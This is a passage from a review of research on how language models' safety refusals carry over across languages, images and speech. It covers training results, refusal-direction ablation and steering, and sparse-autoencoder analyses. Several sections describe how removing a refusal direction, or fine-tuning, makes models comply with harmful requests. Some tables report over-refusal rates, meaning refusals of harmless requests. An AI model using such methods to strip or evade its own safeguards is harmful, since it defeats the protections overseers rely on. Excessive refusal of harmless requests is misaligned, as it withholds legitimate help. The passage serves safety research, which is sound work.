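| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6 | 84.2 |

English training again produced a large part of the gain, though these averages include English. Translating the requests added 14.5 points on the first test and 7.8 on the second. Translating the reasoning as well, which Al Sahili emphasizes, added only 2.1 and 1.0 points. Differences this small in a five-week project with one model and an automatic judge could easily be due to chance. Surprisingly, training with translated reasoning often made the model safer in English than English training did.

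### Training in several languages and testing in new ones

No developer can write safety examples in every language, so it is more practical to ask whether training in several languages protects users of the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this by leaving one language at a time out of their training set. When they left out Bengali, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate in Bengali still fell from around 70% to between 13% and 15% on two tests. With Bengali examples included, it fell to 0.6% and 6.0%.

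Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, worked on a much larger scale. Models often refuse to translate harmful requests, which makes multilingual safety data hard to produce. To avoid these refusals, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the dangerous words in each English request with labelled blanks and had a model translate the resulting template. They then filled the blanks with harmful words to make training requests, or with safe ones to make harmless requests of the same form.

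Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on data in 44 languages and tested them in up to 60. They report that the models improved nearly as much in languages outside the training set as in those in it. But many of the new languages probably had a close relative among the 44, so this is an easier test than transfer from English alone.

The matched harmless requests also let them test whether the training made the models too cautious. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, while its refusals of the harmless versions rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%. In Olmo-3-7B, the attack success rate fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked. Llama's score on a test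 of school mathematics also fell, from 84.0 to 68.5.

#### Self-distillation

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used a model's own English refusals to train it in other languages. Their method needs translated requests but no example answers. It runs two copies of the same model, a frozen teacher and a student:

1. The student receives a harmful request in, for example, Bengali.
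2. The teacher receives the same Bengali request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali.
3. Training changes the student so that its next-word probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

At each position in the answer, the training minimises the divergence

*D* = Σᵥ *p*ₛ(*v*) log(*p*ₛ(*v*)/*p*ₜ(*v*)),

where *p*ₛ and *p*ₜ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible next token *v*. The method gives more weight to positions where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, because these are often the words that decide whether the answer is a refusal.

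Qin and colleagues trained models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table compares their method with two standard ones on Llama-3-8B, using the MultiJail benchmark. It gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe or unusable, though nearly all of this model's failures were unsafe answers.

| Test language | In the training set | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Self-distillation |
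|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Italian | No | 22.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Korean | No | 17.5 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Thai | No | 10.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Javanese | No | 39.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Swahili | No | 69.5 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 4.1 |

All three methods transferred well to most of the new languages. The exception was Swahili, where the standard methods left more than half of the answers unsafe or unusable, while self-distillation left 4.1%. The teacher had the same weights as the untrained student, so the model must already have been able to produce the refusals it learned from. In Llama-3-8B, at least, the main obstacle seems to have been that requests in languages the model handled less well did not reliably trigger refusals it could already produce.

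Qwen3-8B had a different problem. It could not write Swahili well enough to refuse properly, and safety training did not fix that. The better of two versions of the method lowered its failure rate in Swahili only from 94.9% to 63.8%. After training, 57.1% of all its answers were unusable and 6.7% were unsafe.

Training worked best when the teacher saw both the English request and the instruction to reason in English. Llama's average failure rate across the ten test languages was then 2.0%, compared with 7.0% with the request alone and 8.0% with the instruction alone. When the teacher saw a ready-made refusal instead, the failure rate was 11.6%, and the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2 to 18.6. The full method preserved that score, but the main tests did not measure over-refusal.

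Qin and colleagues estimate that generating example answers with GPT-4o would have cost $650 for supervised fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference tuning. Self-distillation avoids this expense but requires good translations of the requests and a model that already refuses reliably in English.

Average results can hide a drop in safety in one language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) tested an existing multilingual training method on Llama-3.2-1B with 313 harmful requests per language. Unsafe answers fell in seven of the eight languages but rose from 109 to 135 in Hebrew.

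### Why toxicity may transfer better than refusal

Li and colleagues contrast their results on toxicity with earlier work in which refusals transferred poorly, and suggest that transfer depends on the task. They cite, for example, findings that preference tuning on mostly English data harmed question answering in other languages, but that English scoring models worked well for training summarisation.

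Differences between the tasks could explain part of the contrast. A model can become less toxic by suppressing the neurons that promote toxic words, whatever the prompt asks for. To refuse a harmful request, the model must also understand it and recognise the harm, even when the request contains no offensive words, so more can go wrong in a language the model knows poorly.

But the experiments also used different languages. Li and colleagues tested only high- and medium-resource languages, while Shen and colleagues found the worst results in languages such as Hausa and Kamba. Krasnodębska and colleagues studied refusals in European languages and found transfer about as strong as in the toxicity experiment. English training cut the 70B model's average attack success rate over all 12 languages from 67.9% to 5.1%, a larger relative fall than it produced in Llama 3's toxicity. Much of the apparent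 difference between toxicity and refusal may therefore come from the choice of languages.

Scoring rules add to the difference. A meaningless continuation counts as non-toxic, so a model that writes worse text after training can get a better toxicity score. Qin and colleagues, however, count a meaningless answer to a harmful request as a failure, so Qwen3-8B scored very badly in Swahili even though few of its answers were unsafe.

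To compare the two tasks fairly, researchers would need to train the same base model to avoid toxic text and to refuse harmful requests, using the same method and a similar number of English examples. They would then test both behaviours in the same languages, including low-resource ones. If refusals still transferred less well than toxicity avoidance to languages the model understands, the task itself would be the likely cause.

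### From text to images

Many image models are a rough version of this experiment, because they are built on language models that had safety training in text before developers added vision. That training usually transfers poorly. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) reviews evidence that these image models comply with harmful requests more readily than the language models they are built on. Training on images and instructions weakens the language model's original safety, but a modest set of safety examples with images can restore it.

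This decline has two possible causes. The vision training may have damaged the backbone's refusals, in which case more text examples might repair them. Alternatively, the projector may turn images into representations that do not trigger the refusal mechanism, as some of the work reviewed by Lee and colleagues found. More text examples would then do little to make the model refuse harmful pictures, but describing each picture in words before the model answers should help. Several existing defences do this, because text is the channel in which the model learned to refuse.

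#### Comparing text-only and multimodal training

Common image tests can make text-only safety methods look better than they are. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that in many of these tests, the typed question itself reveals the danger. A model can then refuse without using the image, so text-only defences appear to work as well as multimodal ones. A test of whether text-only training transfers to images should therefore use neutral questions. Neutral questions also led to far fewer refusals of harmful pictures in the test of ten open image models.

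In the hardest cases, neither the image nor the text is harmful alone. In one example, a user who feels very cold asks for the warmest place to put their hands completely in, and the photograph shows a fire. To answer safely, the model has to infer the danger from the question and the picture together.

Lee and colleagues used 700 ordinary photographs to train two models for such cases. For each photograph, another model wrote one harmless question and one that was dangerous only in combination with the image, which gave 1,400 examples. They compared the results with those of Pragma-VL, an existing method that uses about 123,000 annotated items, a scoring model and reinforcement learning. The table gives the results as percentages.

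| Model | Safety training with images | Safe answers to combined dangers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None added | 26.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,400 examples | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pragma-VL | 61.1 | 42.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None added | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,400 examples | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pragma-VL | 68.9 | 25.0 |

Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave safe answers in only 26.3% of these cases, although it had refused most harmful typed requests in the ten-model test. Its existing safety training did not reliably transfer to dangers the model had to infer from a picture and a question together.

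Just 1,400 multimodal safety examples were enough for a large improvement. Training on this small set also caused much less over-refusal than Pragma-VL, perhaps because half of its questions were harmless. But the set covered exactly the kind of danger in the test, while Pragma-VL is meant to cover a wider range, so the comparison does not show that training on the small set is better overall.

These results also do not show how much text-only training could have achieved. Researchers could find out by replacing each photograph with a written description, training one model on the descriptions and another on the images, and testing both on new images. If the model trained on descriptions did nearly as well, the cheaper text data would be enough. If it learned to handle written scenes but not photographs, the problem would be in the link between the image and the backbone.

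### When safety training is undone

Safety losses can also spread between channels. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs* (2024) found that when fine-tuning in one language made Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2-7B unsafe, the model also became unsafe in other languages. Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect across kinds of harm. When they weakened a model's safety against dangers that arise from an image and a question together, the model also became less safe with explicitly harmful text.

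Shared components would explain why safety losses spread so easily. If several languages rely on the same neurons to refuse, damage to those neurons affects all those languages, as it did when Zhang and colleagues switched off the neurons that weaker languages share with English. Gains can be harder to spread, because strengthening a shared component helps only the channels that already activate it. Because losses can spread, a developer who adapts a model with data in one language needs to repeat the safety tests in the others.

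## How refusal works inside the model across languages

Training experiments show how much of a model's refusal behaviour carries over to another language, but not why the rest is lost. The model may fail to detect that a request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. To find out which, researchers record the model's activations and sometimes change them to see whether its behaviour changes.

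### The refusal direction

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a chat model's activations has a large influence on whether it refuses. To find it, they compared average activations at the same layer and token position:

*r* = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests).

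Dividing *r* by its length gives *r̂*, a vector of length 1 in the same direction. The projection of an activation *x* onto *r̂* is the number *r̂*·*x*, which measures how far *x* extends in that direction.

An invented example with only two numbers per activation shows the calculation. Suppose harmless English requests average (1, 1) and harmful ones average (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *r̂* is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request has a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the average harmless request has a projection of 1.4. A harmful Swahili request with the activation (3, 1.5) has a projection of 3.0. If the model refuses only when the projection is above 4, it will answer the Swahili request.

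Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction. For the average harmful request, it subtracts 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.84, 5.12), and leaves (0.16, −0.12), whose projection onto the direction is zero. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on the part that was removed.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations. For example, adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation for the Swahili request raises its projection from 3 to 6. If the model now refuses, it could already refuse in Swahili, but the request alone had not triggered a refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so a refusal under steering does not show that the model recognised the harm.

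### Directions from one language applied to others

Wang and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction found in English also affects refusal in other languages. They ablated the English direction in Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, then gave the models harmful requests in 14 languages. Compliance rose sharply in every safety-aligned language, even in models that had refused reliably in nearly all of those languages. In Yoruba, Gemma-2-9B's compliance rate rose from 57% to 87%.

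They then ablated directions found in German, Chinese or Thai. Removing any one of the three raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other safety-aligned languages. If the models had a separate refusal mechanism for each language, removing a Thai direction should have left most German refusals intact.

Steering had the opposite effect. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance rate to 0% in most languages, but in Yoruba the rate fell only from 58% to 28%.

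The refusal directions for different languages are interchangeable because they are roughly parallel. Wang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between languages peaked around layer 12 of 32.

Their choice of examples may have made the directions look more alike. Before calculating each language's direction, they discarded harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse, based on the probability it gave to typical opening words of a refusal. The Yoruba direction therefore describes the minority of harmful Yoruba requests that came close to triggering a refusal, and is less informative about the ones the model answered.

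### Weaker separation outside English

If the languages share a refusal mechanism, something else must explain why models comply more often in some of them. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests were less distinct outside English at the layer where they measured the refusal direction. They used the silhouette score. For a request whose average distance is *a* from its own group and *b* from the other group, the score is

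*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

A request scores 0.5 if it is twice as far from the other group as from its own, and 0 if it is equally far from both. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

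The activations for harmful requests that the models answered lay between those for harmless requests and those for harmful requests they refused. This position seems to affect behaviour. When Wang and colleagues shifted the activations for harmful requests the models had answered towards those for refused ones, the models refused nearly all of them. When they shifted activations the other way, the models answered between 20% and 70% of the requests they had refused.

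The researchers infer that the model uses the same refusal step across the languages but recognizes harmful requests less strongly outside English. In the two-number example, the Swahili request's projection was too small to trigger the refusal mechanism, which would have worked if the projection had been larger.

The silhouette scores only partly support this, because they don't predict in which languages the models fail to refuse. Llama's score for separating harmful from harmless requests was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with harmful requests far more often in Yoruba. Qwen shows the same pattern. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even if that group is close to the harmless one.

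A model may also fail to refuse harmful requests even when they are well separated from harmless ones. Suppose harmful Yoruba requests all have projections near 2 and harmless ones all have projections near 1. The two groups separate perfectly, but a model that refuses only when the projection is above 4 will answer every request.

Aziz and colleagues calculated one direction from ten high-resource languages and measured projections onto it in 23 languages. In most of these languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had a higher projection than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This was true even in some languages where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower projections than those in English or French, and the model needed more steering before refusals peaked.

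These results suggest that the models did represent the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. They also fit a caveat from Wang and colleagues, who measured separation at the layer that triggers refusal, although a model may detect harm earlier. Weak separation at that layer could mean that the model did not detect the harm, or that it did and the signal faded before that layer.

Strengthening the signal did not fix every failure. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect harmful requests from the model's activations, and steered the model towards refusal whenever the classifier flagged one. They tested this in six low-resource languages. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still did not refuse, the classifier had missed 94%. Of those that Qwen still did not refuse, it had flagged 68%, but steering had not produced a refusal.

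Qwen did worst in Amharic. The classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests, but 52.1% of all harmful requests were flagged but not refused. The judge recorded only whether each answer was a refusal, so some of these answers may have been unusable text.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova ran the same tests on Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Ablating the English direction raised compliance from 24% to 99% in Belarusian. In Bashkir it rose from 88% to 98%, and in Tajik from 92% to 99%. The last two increases look small because the model had few refusals left to lose. She therefore calculated a normalised effect:

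(after − before) / (1 − before).

For the English direction applied to Belarusian, this is (0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.75 / 0.76, or about 0.99. A value of 1 means ablation removed all refusals, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means the model refused more often than before. The table gives the effects for all 16 combinations, rounded to one decimal place.

| Direction from | Tested in English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
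|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Results for Belarusian were similar to those for English, both as a source of refusal directions and as a language to test them in. The English direction accounts for most of the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding it lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and to 1% in Belarusian. The model can therefore refuse many requests in Bashkir and Tajik when something triggers refusal.

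The directions from Bashkir and Tajik are much less effective. Ivanova concludes that they do not reliably change refusal in any language, but her figures include exceptions. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72% and in English from 5% to 33%. Ablating the Bashkir direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 44% but had no real effect in English.

The effects measured in Bashkir and Tajik are imprecise because the model refuses few requests in these languages, so a small change in compliance is a large share of the refusals. For the Belarusian direction tested in Tajik, the 95% confidence interval for compliance is 94.9% to 97.9%, which gives a normalised effect between about 0.4 and 0.7. The normalised effect of −1.3 for Bashkir corresponds to a fall in compliance from 88% to 72%.

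A refusal direction extracted from Bashkir could work poorly even if Bashkir has no separate refusal mechanism. The difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests captures refusal only if many of the harmful requests trigger it. Otherwise, the difference may mostly reflect topic and wording. The sample may also have been small. The dataset has 260 harmful training requests per language, but if the filter worked as in the original experiment, it removed those the model was not inclined to refuse and may have left only a few dozen in Bashkir and Tajik.

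The Bashkir and Tajik directions might also have worked better if Ivanova had taken them from layers where they were more similar to the English direction. Ivanova used layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was at right angles to the English one. The Bashkir and English directions were more similar at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik and English directions were most similar at layers 20 to 25.

Her silhouette scores fit the weak-recognition account better than those for Llama. They fall from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir, which is close to the order of the compliance rates. But the Yoruba score was 0.29 in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so scores from different models and layers are hard to compare.

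### Strengthening refusal with a direction from another language

A direction from one language can also make a model refuse more in another. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, tested this with rank-one safety injection, which changes the model's weights permanently instead of steering it while it runs. It changes each weight matrix *W* that contributes to the activations to

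*W*′ = *W* + α *r̂* *w̄*ᵀ,

where *w̄* is the average of the matrix's rows and α sets the strength. For a typical input, the extra term pushes the activation slightly along the refusal direction.

They calculated directions from English requests and from their Arabic translations, then tested each direction in both languages on 550 harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Tested in | Before | English direction | Arabic direction |
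|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 79.5 | 92.7 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Arabic | 71.8 | 86.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 95.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Yi-6B | English | 81.3 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Yi-6B | Arabic | 34.6 | 77.8 | 50.9 |

The English and Arabic directions both raised refusal rates in both languages. Qwen had little room to improve, so Yi is the more informative case. Yi's Arabic direction raised its refusal rate to 100% in English but only to 50.9% in Arabic, where the English direction did much better. As with Bashkir, in the language where the model refused least, that language's own direction was the less useful one.

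In English, the change raised these three models' refusal rates on harmless requests by 1.0 to 3.3 percentage points. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't report these rates for Arabic, so over-refusal could account for some of the gain there.

Abu Shairah and colleagues' work on "uncensored" models may help explain why the Bashkir direction failed. They tested four models from the Dolphin series, which its developer had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. When they calculated a direction from each model's ordinary activations and injected it, three of the four became less safe. They then told the models to refuse harmful requests, recalculated the directions, and removed the instruction before testing. The new directions made all four models safer. In one based on Qwen2.5-3B, the refusal rate was 50.0% with no direction injected, 33.6% with the first direction and 86.0% with the second.

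These tests were in English, so language was not the problem. They show that a direction calculated from requests a model seldom refuses can be useless even when the model can still refuse. Researchers could run the same test in Bashkir by telling Qwen to refuse harmful requests before they calculate the direction.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from four African languages. It compares the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language with the same difference in English, and calculates how much of the English signal remains:

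retained signal = 100 × (*r*ₑ·*r*ₗ) / (*r*ₑ·*r*ₑ),

where *r*ₑ is the English difference and *r*ₗ is the difference in the other language. In the two-number example, *r*ₑ was (3, 4). If another language had a difference of (0.6, 0.8), the two would be parallel, with a cosine similarity of 1. But the second is only a fifth as long, so the retained signal would be 20%. The measure can therefore be low because the two differences point in different directions, or because the second one is short.

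The table gives the retained signal in percent for literal translations.

| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |

Eleven of the 12 figures are below 10%, and half are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, where the cosine similarity was 0.46 and the difference was about 59% as long as in English. Locally worded requests gave figures within about 3 percentage points of these. The study concludes that safety training in English does not reliably reach these languages and that the models have no fully universal representation of harm.

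The choice of languages cannot fully explain the conflict with earlier results. Aziz and colleagues also tested Amharic and Swahili in the same Llama and Qwen models and found that projections separated harmful from harmless requests well above chance.

A low retained signal would be compatible with that finding. If harmful and harmless requests differ by 5 points along the direction in English and by 0.5 in another language, the retained signal is 10%, but the two groups in that language can still separate cleanly if individual requests vary little. A negative signal is harder to reconcile with the finding, because harmful requests then have lower projections than harmless ones on average. The signal was negative for Amharic in both models and for Swahili in Qwen.

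#### Possible reasons for the conflict

The choice of layer may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports results from layer 16 for every model, while Aziz and colleagues used the layers where ablation reduced refusals most, which were layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. The six-layer gap in Llama is large enough to matter, but the one-layer gap probably matters little in Qwen, where the retained signal was also low. Both studies used the final token, so token position is a less likely cause.

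The source of the harmless requests may be a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, and Aziz and colleagues all used the same harmless requests translated into every language. The African study instead took its harmless English examples from a dataset of safety prompts, its Twi examples from a collection of English–Twi translations, and those in the other languages from multilingual instruction datasets. The difference between harmful and harmless text in Twi therefore includes differences in topic and format that are absent from the English comparison. A model could have a low retained signal even if it represented harm identically in both languages.

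In the translated datasets, the harmful requests come from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions. The two sets may therefore differ in style as well as harm, and some of that style survives translation. This may make the models seem better at recognising harm than they are. Aziz and colleagues partly checked this by testing their classifiers on harmful requests from other benchmarks. The best classifier for Gemma still averaged 93% accuracy on human-translated requests, but the harmless requests came from the same source.

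Filtering explains some of the contrast with Wang and colleagues, who discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. The African study averaged over all harmful requests, including the many that probably triggered no refusal, so its directions are less likely to represent refusal.

The models may also have understood too little of the requests for their activations to contain much information about harm. Native speakers who read the answers found that most models understood Twi and Amharic poorly. Qwen mistook one Twi request for Wolof and replied in French, and some of its Amharic answers contained corrupted script. By contrast, Llama understood and declined a Swahili request for help with a fake bank account. Llama in Swahili was also the only combination of model and language that retained a substantial signal.

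*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* argues that comprehension was not the main problem, and cites a Swahili answer in which Mistral offered to find a buyer for stolen goods. It calls the answer coherent and says the model clearly understood. But the reviewers of the same example noted that Mistral misunderstood the literal version and had only limited understanding of the local one.

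The study also estimated the models' average probability of beginning a refusal at about 1%. This estimate is probably too low because it counted only a fixed list of standard refusal phrases. Using different requests and an automatic judge, Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili requests and Qwen refused 22.9%.

The African-language study recorded activations without changing them, so it could not test whether the English refusal mechanism can work in these languages. Its low retained signals are therefore weak evidence against a shared refusal step. Steering experiments in Bashkir and Tajik tested this more directly, and the English direction triggered many refusals. The African results are better evidence that harmful requests rarely activate the mechanism in languages the model understands poorly.

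### Safety features and language features

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed picture than a single direction, which averages over everything that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used them to study every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in eight languages.

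For each language and layer, the researchers selected the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a safe one. They did the same for features that identify the language of the request. To measure the overlap between two sets, they divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets. Two sets of five that share three features contain seven distinct features, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

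Safety features carried almost no information in the early layers and were most predictive late in the model. In Qwen and Gemma, their predictive power peaked in the last third of the layers in all eight languages. The same was true of most languages in Llama, but the signal for harmful English answers peaked at layer 19 of 32. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* also found that languages differ most in the later part of a Qwen model, where high-resource languages have more safety neurons.

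In Llama and Gemma, languages shared these features most in the middle layers, which come before the layers where the safety signals peaked. In Gemma's middle layers, the features for safe answers in German and Chinese had an average overlap of 0.43. In Qwen, languages shared the features most in the late layers, where the overlap between Indonesian and Vietnamese reached 0.60.

In the late layers of all three models, English shared the fewest safety features with other languages. Its overlap with any other language was at most 0.03 in Llama and 0.04 in Gemma. Upadhyaya and Sikdar think this raises doubts about relying on transfer from English.

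Yet ablating the English direction disables refusal in many languages. The two results may come from different stages of processing. The refusal directions in Llama come from around layers 10 to 12, near the start of its middle third, while the isolated English features are in the last third. By then, the model may be preparing the words of its answer, which differ between languages even when the decision to refuse is the same. The late-layer analysis also includes only the five best predictors, so it could miss weaker features that the languages share.

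Safety features can also be entangled with features for the language itself, so changing one may affect the other. Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested this by removing Vietnamese features for safe answers at layer 19 and replacing those for harmful answers with their Chinese counterparts. The table shows how similar the Vietnamese and Chinese features were (1 means parallel) and how the answers changed.

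| Model | Similarity of features | Change in harmful answers (points) | Change in share of text in Vietnamese (points) | Fully fluent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | −6.3 | −0.4 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | −1.9 | −5.1 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | −4.0 | −61.3 | 64 |

Harmful answers fell slightly in all three models, but Qwen largely stopped answering in Vietnamese. Krasnodębska and colleagues saw a similar side effect when English refusal training led a small Llama model to answer Czech and Slovak questions in other languages.

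Upadhyaya and Sikdar argue that the similarity of features predicts this damage before anyone changes the model. The three models in the table fall in the predicted order, but that would happen by chance one time in six. Results from a test in Hindi only partly match the prediction. Gemma's safety features were barely entangled with Hindi, and 95% of its answers stayed fluent when the features for harmful answers were removed. But 79% of Qwen's answers stayed fully fluent, compared with 76% of Llama's, although Qwen's safety features were slightly more entangled with Hindi than Llama's.

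Developers may be able to avoid the side effect by choosing safety features at right angles to the language features. In another Vietnamese test, this kept the answers in Vietnamese but reduced harmful answers by only 12.4% in relative terms, compared with 20.4% when the safety and language features were entangled.

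## How refusal works inside the model for images and speech

The English refusal direction works in many other languages, but harmful requests in low-resource languages often activate it too weakly. Images and speech could be different, because they reach the backbone through an encoder and usually a projector. The backbone may reuse the refusal mechanism it learned from text, or training on images and audio may have given it a separate one. To find out, researchers remove or strengthen the parts of a model that control refusal of text requests, then check whether its refusal of requests made through speech or images changes too.

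### Speech

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested whether refusal of spoken requests depends on the audio front end or on the text backbone. They made 588 pairs of requests in 14 categories of harm. Each pair matched a harmful request from a publicly available safety test with a harmless one on the same subject, such as a request for malware and a question about how security teams contain it. They used a speech generator to convert all the requests to audio.

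Foo and Lee measured how strongly a model leaned towards refusal at the first token of its answer. Their refusal margin is

*G* = log Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ) − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where *z* is the model's score for a possible first token, *i* runs over typical openings of a refusal ("I'm", "Sorry") and *j* over typical openings of a helpful answer ("Sure", "Here"). For harmful spoken requests, the average margin in Qwen2.5-Omni was 6.85. At that margin, the refusal openings are together about 940 times as likely as the helpful ones.

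They used ten of the fourteen categories of harm to calculate the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several points in the model, then removed that difference at one point at a time. The table shows how each removal changed the margin for harmful requests from the other four categories.

| Where Foo and Lee removed the direction | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector | −0.013 |
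| Projector, 16 directions at once | −0.14 |
| Backbone, layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Backbone, layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Backbone, layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Backbone, layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Backbone, layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, so the model no longer favoured refusal on average. Removing the equivalent direction at the projector had almost no effect. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any point.

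To see whether speech and text use the same mechanism, Foo and Lee gave the backbone the same requests in writing and calculated a second direction from the text. When the model processed speech, removing this text direction had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. When it processed typed requests, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, so they overlap heavily but are not identical.

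These results suggest that Qwen2.5-Omni refuses spoken requests largely by using what its backbone learned from text. The front end still has some effect, since the margin fell by 4.7 when Foo and Lee set the encoder's whole output to zero in a test with 16 clips. They could also have missed a mechanism spread over many directions in the projector.

Qwen2.5-Omni may be an easy case for transfer between text and speech. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that audio and text occupy overlapping regions in this model's backbone, and attributes the overlap to the lack of a projector that compresses the audio. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the model's refusal signal whether the data was audio or text. In another model, the same data weakened refusal when presented as audio but not as text, so how far speech and text share a refusal mechanism probably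 depends on the architecture.

#### Information a model contains and information it uses

A simple calculation on a model's activations can separate harmful requests from harmless ones even if the model does not use that information to decide whether to refuse. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a random harmful recording had a higher projection than a random harmless one at least 99.7% of the time at every backbone layer tested. Yet removing the direction at layer 8 had about one-seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16.

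The information at layer 8 may still matter, because later layers may restore it after a researcher removes it (self-repair). When Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01, or 85% of the drop at layer 16. But this range includes layer 15, which has a large effect by itself, so the test does not show that the earlier layers matter.

The same caution applies to Aziz and colleagues' classifiers. They detected harmful requests in low-resource languages, but this does not show that the models used that information.

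#### Limits of the speech experiment

The choice of harmless requests inflated the main figure of −7.10. Foo and Lee generated these requests from templates, while most of the harmful ones were ordinary commands, so the direction partly reflects the form of the request. When they recalculated the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, about a quarter of the original.

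The effect of −1.79 is still far larger than the −0.03 at layer 8. But in a control test, directions calculated from two sets of harmless requests changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by as much as 1.89, so some differences between harmless requests, though not most, would produce an effect as large as −1.79. The 99% transfer figure also comes from the template design, so some of the overlap between text and speech may reflect the form of the requests.

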